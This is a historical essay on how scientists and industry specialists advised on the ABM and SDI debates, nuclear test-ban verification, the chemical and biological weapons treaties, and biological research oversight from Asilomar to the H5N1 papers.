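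The committee mostly upheld Wohlstetter and criticised his opponents. It found that Rathjens had misread a Pentagon chart and omitted data that would have weakened his case. Weinberg and Wiesner had "ascribed official validity" to calculations that lacked it, in the words of *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, an entry in the Congressional Record. Hoeber and McGarvey thought the MIT group's treatment of costs was worse, because the group had charged the whole price of a 12-site system to the defence of Minuteman, although some sites served other purposes.

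Some of these faults were real, and Rathjens admitted to one. He had accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had assumed that it could not replace 15% of them. In the calculation above, correcting this raises the surviving share from 5% to about 8%. Rathjens was right to concede the mistake, but it made little difference to the argument.

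Several people challenged the society's right to judge. Doty observed that none of the six people it criticised belonged to the society or considered himself an operations researcher, and that the committee had acted like a court without a court's rules. The journal's editor replied that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a specialty in a scientific directory. Paul Gottfried, a member of the society, made a better case for the inquiry in a letter. He argued that scientists who testify to Congress on the strength of their professional reputations should accept professional scrutiny, and that nobody referees the transcript of a hearing. He had a point, because an audience of laypeople cannot spot a misread chart.

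The committee's choice of question damaged the inquiry more than its lack of jurisdiction did. It examined whether Minuteman was vulnerable, as Wohlstetter had asked, but not whether Safeguard would work. Its members knew they were omitting something, and the last pages of their critique call the failure to discuss how much defence was needed "a basic failure to deal with a most fundamental issue". The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, answered that a study of everything would have been far beyond the committee's means. That is a fair reason for a narrow study, but not for naming offenders in a dispute the study only partly covered. Newspaper readers had no way of knowing that the committee had not examined the critics' main argument.

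The committee also held the two sides to different standards. It spent nine pages on how Soviet retargeting might work, because Wohlstetter had only claimed that it was possible. But when the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky doubted that Soviet submarines could keep Minuteman pinned in its silos while other missiles were on their way, the committee said doubters must consider all reasonable tactics and show that none would succeed. It also wanted supporters of the ABM to find one reasonable set of future conditions in which the system was desirable, and opponents to show that it was undesirable in every one. Stanley La Vallee, who otherwise approved of the inquiry, compared this with licensing drugs. Regulators would approve every drug if a single benefit were enough to pass it, and no drug if a single side effect were enough to refuse it.

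Philip Morse, the society's first president, publicly dissociated himself from the report. He had directed operations research for the US Navy during the war, and had learned that weapons used in battle were typically about a third as effective as their designers had promised. Intelligence about the enemy could be just as unreliable. Predictions based on such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten until battle data corrected them, and nobody had battle data about nuclear war. Morse therefore thought it unscientific to argue over whether 5% or 25% of the missiles would survive, and he preferred to trust people with broad experience of evaluating weapons. The weakness of his advice is that the experienced people disagreed too, and a senator cannot easily tell sound judgement from seniority. But he saw better than the committee did that the debate had plenty of people who could do the calculations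 and lacked people with practical knowledge of how complicated weapons behave in use.

Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to the society's president that it had performed "a magnificent service" and that experts would now be more careful when testifying to Congress. Doty feared that fewer would testify. He suggested that congressional committees hire a small, balanced panel of respected specialists for the length of a session. The panel would question witnesses, demand written answers and report on what remained in dispute. Its members would stay out of the public argument while they served.

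Such a panel probably would not have changed the vote in August 1969, although Nixon won by only 51 to 50 and anything might have tipped it. In a speech preserved in the Congressional Record, one senator remarked that every colleague had surely concluded that the answers supported the position he already held. The administration also made a political case, that Safeguard would be useful in talks with the Soviet Union. This did not depend on the technical case, and Doty notes that nobody seriously challenged it. The critics' arguments had more effect later. In 1970 the Senate cut the part of the programme meant to defend the whole country, and in 1972 a treaty limited both sides to a few sites. Robert Machol, ORSA's president at the time of the inquiry, wrote a decade later in *The ORSA Guidelines Report* that the debate had been worthwhile because the public had heard the technical arguments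 in full for the first time.

### A program that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, studied sensors and weapons, many in orbit, that would pick out thousands of warheads among decoys and destroy them in about half an hour. Physicists again based their arguments on calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated in 1984 that the defence would need 2,400 laser satellites, then lowered its estimate to about 300 after other physicists found errors. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that the beam weapons under consideration needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality.

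David Parnas, a leading authority on software design, raised a different kind of doubt. He had worked for years on software for American military aircraft and had no objection to defence work as such. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the SDI organisation on computing, and resigned within weeks. He explained why in eight short essays, published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

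His argument starts from a difference between programs and most other things engineers build. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer the results for those in between. A program can handle a million cases correctly and fail on the next, because a tiny change in its input can send it down a different path. A program with just 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible combinations of them, and a computer that checked a thousand a second would need about 35 years to try them all. Programs of the size SDI needed would have vastly more combinations.

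In Parnas's account, large programs become dependable through use. Their designers learn what the program must do, run it in realistic conditions, and repair the faults that users find. SDI would offer none of these opportunities. The enemy would decide what the warheads and decoys looked like, so the designers could not know the requirements. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack as a test, and a battle would be over before a programmer could find a fault, let alone fix it. Parnas also argued that better programming methods, artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of correctness would not remove the difficulty. A proof, for example, shows that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a specification for SDI that they trusted.

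Parnas argued that even if engineers produced a program that worked, nobody would have good reason to trust it before a real attack. The United States would therefore not dare to give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that the defence might work and would build more missiles.

### The computer scientists who disagreed

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, accepted much of this. Its report in December 1985 criticised the SDI organisation's contractors for designing weapons and sensors first and treating software as an add-on. But its members thought the software was feasible if designers chose a simple structure from the start. Each battle station would act largely on its own, with only loose coordination, so that a fault in one would not disable the others and tests on a few would show how the whole system would perform. The panel's chairman,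 Danny Cohen, and a colleague, Charles Seitz, defended this view against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in a public debate at MIT.

Parnas answered that the stations would not be independent, because they would have to share data to follow targets and to tell warheads from decoys. Dividing the system up also protects it much better against random breakdowns than against a mistake that every station shares. Suppose ten stations each have a one in ten chance of failing in battle. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the stations run the same program and the cause is a fault in that program, the chance could be close to one in ten.

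Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive at Bell Laboratories, compared SDI to the American telephone network, which was also large and dispersed and ran reliably on software. The comparison supports Parnas at least as much, since millions of callers test the telephone network every day and engineers repair it as they go, which would not have been possible with SDI. The network also failed in January 1990, when one faulty line of code made failures spread from switch to switch and cut off much of AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours.

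Other supporters of SDI said that a defence did not have to be perfect, because even a leaky one would make an attacker uncertain of success. This is a sound reply to anyone who demands a program without errors, but it does not address the fear that the whole system might fail at once. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment, which had no stake in the programme, concluded in a 1988 study that there was a significant chance of a catastrophic failure the first time the system was used in a real war. Parnas had not convinced every specialist, but the office had come to agree with his main point.

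### Why the argument about software came late

Computing experts had raised the software problem before 1985. J. C. R. Licklider, a pioneer of interactive computing, wrote about it in a 1969 book against the ABM that Wiesner helped to edit. The same year, the programmer and textbook writer Daniel McCracken organised a group called Computer Professionals Against ABM. They had little influence on the debate, which was mostly about warhead yields and radar. That August, IEEE Spectrum (1969), a magazine for electrical engineers, published a case against the ABM by Rathjens and a case for it by the strategist Donald Brennan.

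In *Arguments that Count* (2013), Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology at Cornell University, explains the delay. She argues that experts persuade outsiders using a *disciplinary repertoire*, a stock of established rules, calculations and accepted ways of solving problems. Physicists had one by the 1950s. They could calculate how far a blast would reach or how bright a laser had to be, and other physicists could check the answer. They also sat on the committees that advised presidents. Programming in 1969 was closer to a craft. The phrase "software engineering" had only just come into general use, after a NATO conference in 1968. Programmers who said that very large programs always went wrong were speaking from experience and had no formula to support the claim, so it sounded like opinion. By 1985 software engineering had textbooks, research journals and a record of well-studied failures,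 and Parnas could argue from principles that his colleagues recognised.

This explains the timing well, though there were other causes. SDI relied more heavily on automatic control than Safeguard had, and an insider who resigned in protest was bound to get more attention than an outside group. The physicists of 1969 also saw the problem. Garwin and Doty doubted Soviet retargeting because it depended on computers that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. But in assessing Safeguard itself, they concentrated on its radars and its supply of interceptors, which they could count. Safeguard, too, would have had to work the first time without a realistic rehearsal.

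Slayton's account also shows a risk in asking for numbers. The disputed number of laser satellites fell from 2,400 to 300 because people could check it, which is an advantage over an expert's impression. Parnas had no such figure. He could instead give lawmakers conditions to look into: whether the designers knew what the system would face, whether anyone could test it, and whether there would be time to repair it. Lawmakers could see that SDI met none of these conditions without knowing how to program.

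The argument over SDI changed more than the decision to pursue it. Congress kept funding the programme with billions of dollars a year, though less than Reagan requested. By 1987 officials were planning a first stage that would disrupt a Soviet attack without stopping all of it, which would make a software failure less disastrous. The programme shrank after the Cold War ended, for reasons that had little to do with software. Reagan had announced his goal before any panel had studied the computing, and software specialists might have had more effect if somebody had consulted them first. An early warning would probably not have stopped the research, but it would have made it harder to promise the public a shield.

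## How did treaty negotiators use scientists and industry practitioners?

Reagan announced a goal before consulting software specialists. In 1958, President Eisenhower had done the reverse with the Soviet Union, sending scientists to settle the facts before diplomats began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. In arms control, which some people now want to copy for AI, negotiators have since used technical people in several other ways.

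### A technical question in Geneva

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to stop testing nuclear weapons, partly because the public feared radioactive fallout. The United States would not sign a ban until there was a system for detecting violations, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts work out how to detect a secret test. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that the scientists would handle a "purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998).

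The choice of delegates was still political. Of the three Americans, the physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral. The State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August. The delegates agreed fairly readily about explosions in the air and the sea, which give off sound waves and, in the air, radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, and thousands of earthquakes a year produce similar ones. The experts had measurements from just one such explosion, an American test in Nevada called Rainier, with a force of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

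The experts did have one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should drop first at some stations, and a clear drop at any station rules out an explosion. The Western experts wanted clear readings from five stations for each event, so the number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the system had to detect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the rival designs for the system.

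| Design | Control posts on land | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | Spaced to hear explosions in the air, with existing earthquake stations covering underground tests |
| American estimate | about 650 | Identify 90% of underground events of one kiloton and above |
| British compromise, which the conference adopted | 160–170 | Identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons and above |

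Seismologists could not determine whether monitoring should aim to detect nuclear tests down to one kiloton or only down to five, because the answer depended on how much a country could gain from small secret tests and how many foreign observers the Soviet Union would accept. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) concludes that scientists with "very skimpy instructions" set the standard for the United States, and that nobody at the top of the government had deliberately chosen it.

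The experts also recommended inspecting the sites of events that the posts could not identify. They estimated that there would be 20 to 100 such events a year above five kilotons. They left open whether a country could veto an inspection. In their report, they called the whole system "workable and effective". The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on it and to stop American tests for a year once talks began.

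The Soviet side made three concessions to get an agreed text, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA: 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, foreign observers on some Soviet debris-collection flights, and agreement in principle to inspections. Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union wanted a system it could cheat. Scoville says that every Western delegate who discussed the matter with him had changed their mind. The conference therefore provided good evidence about Soviet intentions, though Dulles had sent the scientists to study something else.

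### The big hole

In October 1958, just before the diplomats met, the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. The new readings suggested that Rainier had produced weaker waves than the experts had thought, and its estimated magnitude fell from 4.25 to 4.06. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the revision meant that about 50% more earthquakes were the size of the explosion. First motions were also harder to read than expected. In January 1959 American negotiators told Tsarapkin that the agreed system would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons.

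Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, showed that a country could cheat on a test ban by muffling its explosions. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of cracking and flowing, so much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated a reduction of up to 300 times, which could make a 300-kiloton explosion look like one kiloton. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly favoured a ban, checked the theory and helped to present it to the Soviet delegation. Jacobson and Stein treat Bethe's conduct as proof that a scientist's training can outweigh political hopes.

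Such candour did not cross the table. When scientists from both countries met again in November and December 1959, each side read the same data in its own government's favour. The Soviet team left out readings from distances at which seismic waves arrive weakly, while the Americans kept them. The two teams therefore drew different lines through the points, where M is the magnitude and Y the force in kilotons:

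American: M = 3.65 + log Y
Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet team 4.2. The Americans then estimated that the system would have to distinguish explosions of that size from 25,000 earthquakes a year. The Soviet estimate was 7,400 at first and 3,000 in the final report. Barth found that every scientist's position matched their nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to reach either answer, and the records contain no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

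Both answers were wrong. By 1981 seismologists had worked out from many more explosions that a one-kiloton test in typical Nevada rock has a magnitude of about 3.9, almost exactly halfway between the two. At the site in Kazakhstan the Soviet Union later developed for underground testing, the figure was about 4.45, so tests there were easier to detect than even the Soviet delegation had claimed. The American seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales say the true number was about zero.

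By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had demanded in 1963, but the American and Soviet governments had already settled for banning tests everywhere except underground. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

### Verdicts on the scientists

The political scientist Robert Gilpin thought the American delegates of 1958 made "regrettable errors" because they had too little political guidance, and he did not think better scientists would have avoided them. According to Levine's review, *Mixing Science with Politics* (1962), the main lesson of Gilpin's book is that an expert advising on policy speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen, and that both the expert and the official should know this. Levine added that Gilpin did not follow this advice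 himself, since his sympathies lay closer to the opponents of a ban and he did not say so in the book.

According to FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an article about Gilpin's book, his remedy was to bring scientists with opposing politics together to argue. The 1958 delegation had been built on much the same idea, although illness forced Lawrence to leave partway through. Argument between opponents can expose a hidden assumption, but it could not supply the missing measurements or establish how small a test the president needed to catch.

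In a 1964 essay, Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who later defended Safeguard, argued that natural scientists carried their authority into military strategy without having studied it. Jacobson and Stein found this persuasive, and it anticipates what Collins and Evans would say about scientists outside their specialism. The Geneva system offers some support for his argument. According to the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the ban, Bethe's panel, whose work shaped the American position, had not studied deliberate evasion. How a determined cheat would behave is a question for strategists as much as physicists. But physicists at RAND found the muffling method, at Teller's suggestion, and Teller went beyond physics as freely as any supporter of the ban.

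The physicists' ignorance of seismology did at least as much damage. Bethe's panel had no seismologist, and neither did the president's science advisory committee until 1962, though seismologists did advise the delegation in Geneva. Officials also needed to know, but didn't, that magnitudes had an error of about 0.4 either way. Earthquakes are about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so that error could put estimates of their number off by a factor of 2.5 in either direction.

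Jacobson and Stein judge the delegates less harshly than Gilpin did. They think the technical work was as good as anyone could have done on the evidence, and they blame the assignment instead. The American government was so divided that it might never have negotiated at all without the experts' report. But the Soviet Union then treated the report as binding, so the Americans could no longer easily accept fewer control posts in exchange for more inspections. In a 1961 report to the new Kennedy administration, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, Fisk and his fellow advisers warned that positions on a test ban should not be "controlled by the technical issues".

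American policy changed accordingly. From 1962, officials first agreed on a technical assessment within their own government, then sent scientists to Geneva to brief the other delegations informally. These briefings did much to persuade the neutral countries, which had been sceptical of new American findings.

### Twenty years of practice

Sweden was the only one of the eight neutral countries at those talks to keep technical advisers permanently on its delegation. In 1962 its representative, Alva Myrdal, pointed out that about 800 seismic stations already existed around the world, and that countries might do better to link them than to build a new network. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed, to study how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. Most of its members were seismologists, from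 both sides of the Cold War and from neutral states. The group held its twenty-first formal session in March 1986 under a Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman (Conference on Disarmament, 1986).

The group designed a system for exchanging data, tested it, and revised it. This was a much narrower job than that of the 1958 experts, because the group did not have to judge whether monitoring was good enough for a treaty. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) lists three worldwide trials. The third began in 1995 and, according to the planning paper *GSETT 3*, was meant to be a realistic rehearsal of collecting, sending and processing data quickly. By contrast, the scientists in 1958 agreed on a control post that nobody had built, and the first prototype did not start work until October 1960.

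Practice also reduced the number of stations the network needed. A 1994 design had about 50 stations, some 20 of them arrays of several instruments, and its designers expected it to detect weaker signals than people in 1960 had expected from 160 or more arrays. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, could therefore start from a seismic network that had already run. Some of the people involved also went on to work on the treaty. According to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute, Svein Mykkeltveit joined the group in 1986, helped to plan the third trial, and then worked on verification at the treaty's preparatory commission until 2019.

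The comparison is slightly too favorable to the group. The group had twenty years because governments were in no hurry to ban tests. A permanent technical study can serve as an excuse for delay, as Khrushchev suspected in 1958. The end of the Cold War made the treaty possible. The treaty still has not come into force, and better seismology cannot change that, because some countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

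### Inspections that a factory can live with

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A treaty banning chemical weapons therefore raised a problem that seismologists never had, because it would have to let inspectors into private factories, whose owners had trade secrets and customers to protect.

Arms control groups supported a ban on chemical weapons from the early 1970s, according to Trapp (2012), *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Unlike those groups and most diplomats, chemical companies knew what an inspector would see in a working plant and what a competitor could learn from it. In the United States, the companies helped write the rules on inspections and confidential information. Their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ran seven full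 trial inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a 1997 fact sheet supporting Senate ratification. Other countries did similar work. In February 1992, Australia gave the negotiators a report on its own trial inspection and a survey of its chemical industry.

A trial inspection lets a manager who worries that inspectors will steal secrets find out which gauges or documents would reveal them, and whether inspectors could still do their job if those were covered. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, contains many compromises between protecting secrets and giving inspectors access. Plants that handle the more dangerous of the commercially used chemicals get at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection, which may last up to 96 hours. Plants that make bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene get 120 hours' notice, and the visit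 may last no more than a day. If one country accuses another and demands a special inspection, the accused country may cover sensitive equipment, but must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way.

These rules make inspections less rigorous, since a plant with five days' warning could hide a lot. Inspectors can still check whether its equipment and records fit what the company says it makes, and large-scale production is hard to disguise completely.

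According to a companion fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, the association's 193 members had more than 90% of American capacity to make basic chemicals, and the association had supported the treaty for more than a decade. Its backing gave senators some reason to believe the burden on business was tolerable. Some business witnesses still testified against the treaty, and the paperwork may have been easier for large companies with legal departments than for small ones.

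Companies had interests of their own as well as knowledge. Few wanted the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. The industry still has interests to protect. ICCA, the international council of chemical industry associations, argues that the inspectorate's remit limits its work on chemical safety, and that some of this work could imply that the industry is "fundamentally unsafe". That may be a fair reading of the treaty, but any industry might be expected to say this about its inspectors. An official should therefore treat it as an issue advocate's view, even though nobody knows the plants better than the industry does.

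### What could an inspector find in a vaccine plant?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added them. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, small teams would have made short visits to some of them, and a country that suspected another of violating the treaty could have asked for an investigation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

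Germs are harder to inspect than chemicals because they multiply. An inspector at a chemical plant can compare what came in with what went out. But bacteria that divide every half hour grow about a million-fold in ten hours if they have enough food. A cheater therefore needs to keep only a tiny stock, and inspectors learn little by measuring it. The same tanks can also make a vaccine or a weapon, and workers can clean them between uses.

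American officials concluded that the draft would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and government biodefence laboratories. The American drug industry's trade association, which had backed the chemical treaty, accepted the idea of investigating suspected violations but opposed routine visits. A company's most valuable secret may be the conditions in which it grows a strain, and a visitor could learn them quickly. A false accusation could also ruin a medicine's reputation.

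Many European diplomats and arms control groups, including biologists at the Federation of American Scientists, thought the protocol was worth having. Amy Smithson, an arms control specialist then at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, brought together drug and biotechnology specialists from industry to ask what they thought. They thought little of the draft, because its visits were too short and its teams too small to tell a legal plant from an illegal one. But they did not think the task impossible, and they designed inspections of their own. In 2014 Smithson presented their plan to Congress, along with the experience of United Nations inspectors in Iraq, to challenge the American position that nobody can monitor the convention (Gluck 2014, *Amy Smithson Testifies before Congress on Biological Weapon Threats*).

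Iraq is the best evidence on what inspectors can find, and it supports both sides of the debate. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told inspectors that a plant called Al Hakam made animal feed. They grew suspicious, partly because Iraq could not account for tonnes of imported food for growing bacteria. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons agents, and a month later, after a senior official defected, it admitted loading them into weapons. Specialists with time and access had exposed the cover story, but they had needed four years and powers that no government would accept unless it had lost a war.

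The protocol's defenders replied that critics were asking too much of it. They wanted declarations and visits to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and to give countries somewhere to take a suspicion. They did not expect each visit to prove innocence. A simple calculation shows why the two sides could talk past each other. Suppose a visit to a guilty plant uncovers the violation 30% of the time, and never condemns an innocent one. An official who thought there was a 10% chance that a plant was guilty would still put it at about 7% after a clean visit. The critics were right that this is poor reassurance. A government that plans to cheat, though, has to worry about every future visit, and its chance of escaping five of them is only

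0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17%

That figure assumes that the visits are independent. A method of hiding the work that fools one team will probably fool the next, and visits spread at random over many sites would rarely reach the same plant five times. The defenders' argument is sound in principle, but it needed more frequent or more thorough visits than the draft offered. Smithson's scientists had said much the same.

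The defenders' better argument is that a weak protocol could have been strengthened later. In 2025, Shearer, Vahey and colleagues' *BWC Article X* still described the convention as having neither a protocol nor institutional support. Smithson's critics could fairly object that a better plan was no use if no government adopted it.

### Did the experts form a community?

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that experts sometimes change treaties by forming an *epistemic community*, a network of people with a recognised claim to knowledge about a policy subject. Members may come from different professions, but they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy goal. Adler argues that American physicists, economists and strategists formed such a community around 1960. Their central idea was that two nuclear powers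 are safer if neither can hope to win a nuclear war. Governments had no experience of such a war to learn from, so they relied unusually heavily on theory. American officials adopted the idea, Soviet officials came to share it, and it shaped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Adler's account fits the ABM Treaty fairly well. Several scientists who had opposed Safeguard in 1969 belonged to the network he describes, and their arguments had more success in the treaty than in the Senate vote. His account fits the test ban less well. In 1958 the American scientists shared standards of evidence, which is why Bethe could accept Latter's theory, but they wanted opposite policies. In 1959 the American and Soviet scientists could not even agree on which readings to count.

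The Group of Scientific Experts comes closer to fitting Adler's theory, since its members learned over twenty years to trust a common set of instruments and procedures. But their shared project was a monitoring network, and they may not have needed to agree about nuclear weapons at all. Adler's theory also starts with experts who already share beliefs and follows those beliefs into government, whereas here governments appointed the experts and gave them their work, and the experts came to agree largely through the trials.

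In the chemical talks, companies and arms control groups had different values and different reasons for wanting a treaty. They only needed to agree on rules for inspections, and trial inspections helped them find rules they could accept. This looks more like a well-informed bargain than a community with shared values. In the biological talks, people disagreed about the central factual question of what a visit could find, and the American government sided with those who expected visits to find the least.

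In Adler's theory, politicians have to select an idea before it can spread, so the failure doesn't contradict it. Adler also admits that the arms controllers were several factions united mainly against common rivals. Both points are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. If a community can be divided and can lose, almost any group of experts qualifies, and historians will be tempted to find one wherever a treaty succeeded. A fair test would identify the members and their shared beliefs before the negotiations ended. Applying that test to the biological protocol in 2000 would have identified at least two communities, which disagreed about the purpose of inspectors.

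## Who should judge whether biological research is too dangerous?

The negotiators of the biological weapons protocol argued about what inspectors could find in other people's laboratories. Since the 1970s, biologists have also had to judge experiments by their own colleagues, most of whom wanted to understand or treat disease. Such work is dangerous because there could be an accident or somebody could misuse the results. Each time biologists judged it, a few people chose the participants, and this affected which dangers they discussed.

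### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from an animal virus into a common gut bacterium. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged him to stop, and he called off the work early in 1972. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) explains why the warning came from a neighbouring field. Most pioneers of recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology, and few had learned the routines microbiologists use to avoid infecting themselves.

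In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment until an international conference had discussed the risks (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 people attended, according to Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025).

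All five organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were scientists, as were the members of the three working groups that prepared the discussion. The National Academy of Sciences' programme, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists a lawyer's talk on public policy on the first afternoon and three more talks by lawyers on the third evening. The organisers asked one of the evening speakers to "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists recalls having the job of making the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if something dangerous escaped. The scientists adopted a statement the morning after the evening talks. The lawyers may have made them readier to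 agree, but the organisers had not invited the lawyers to change the question under discussion.

The organisers of the Asilomar meeting excluded biological weapons from the agenda. They said the 1972 convention covered these weapons, but they also feared an alarmist reaction, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union sent three scientists to the meeting while planning secret weapons work that would use the new technique. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), notes that the organisers also left out the genetic alteration of human beings, and says the meeting concentrated "on the means, not the ends".

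At the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, scientists agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match it to the estimated risk, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises. They also defined four levels of physical containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on this basis the next year and relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research. The rules may have prevented accidents, or the hazards may have been small to begin with. It is hard to tell which, because no one ran the same experiments without the rules.

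The choice of people also affected the guidelines. Four members of an NIH committee wrote the first draft, and other biologists organised a petition against it because they thought it was too weak. Four members then prepared a tougher draft, and only one of them had worked on the first, according to rosters compiled by Peterson. A professor of government and a bioethicist joined the committee in 1976. That year the NIH director also consulted a much more mixed group, including a judge, a student, a laboratory technician and a former presidential adviser on consumer affairs. A draft already existed by then, so these people could ask for better safeguards but had little chance to ask what the research was for. Jasanoff objects to late public consultation for this reason.

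In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them specialists in it, to review the federal rules. After months of hearings, the panel approved the work with a few extra safeguards. This is one case, but it counts against the suspicion that the scientists had written lax rules to suit themselves.

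People still disagree about whether Asilomar is a model or a warning. In 2000 one of its lawyers brought many of the original leaders together with historians, ethicists and officials to discuss this. They concluded that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the discussion to safety. Critics such as Weiner consider that narrowing its chief fault. The conference is a good model for people who have accepted that a line of research should go ahead and want to know how to do it safely. It is much less useful to people who disagree about whether to do the research at all.

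NIH may soon replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut the paperwork for low-risk work. Before proposing it, NIH held six regional listening sessions where both researchers and members of the public could speak.

### Two papers about bird flu

Misuse, which Asilomar's organisers had set aside, became the main question in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and they wanted to publish. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether they should. The board, which advises on research that others could misuse, includes specialists in public health and security as well as microbiologists.

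Three meetings considered the papers within four months.

| Meeting | Who took part | Advice on Kawaoka's paper | Advice on Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| US board, December 2011 | Members from several fields | Withhold key details | Withhold key details |
| World Health Organization, February 2012 | Mostly flu researchers, including both authors | Publish in full | Publish in full |
| US board, March 2012 | The US board again, with advice from flu experts and security information | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish after revision (12 votes to 6) |

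MDedge, a medical news service, pointed out that the March decision brought the American board into agreement with the international panel. A sceptic could say that flu researchers had protected their own field and that the board had given in to them.

New facts explain part of the change. Both authors had revised their papers to clarify their results. The NIH director's statement, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012), says the board also considered the views of flu experts, unpublished data on the disease in people, and security information. By then the board faced a starker choice between publication and suppression, because officials had not found a workable way to give the withheld details only to people who needed them. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the day before the announcement, the government had introduced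 a policy of reviewing research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including this virus. A member who wanted a check on future experiments therefore no longer had to block these papers to get one.

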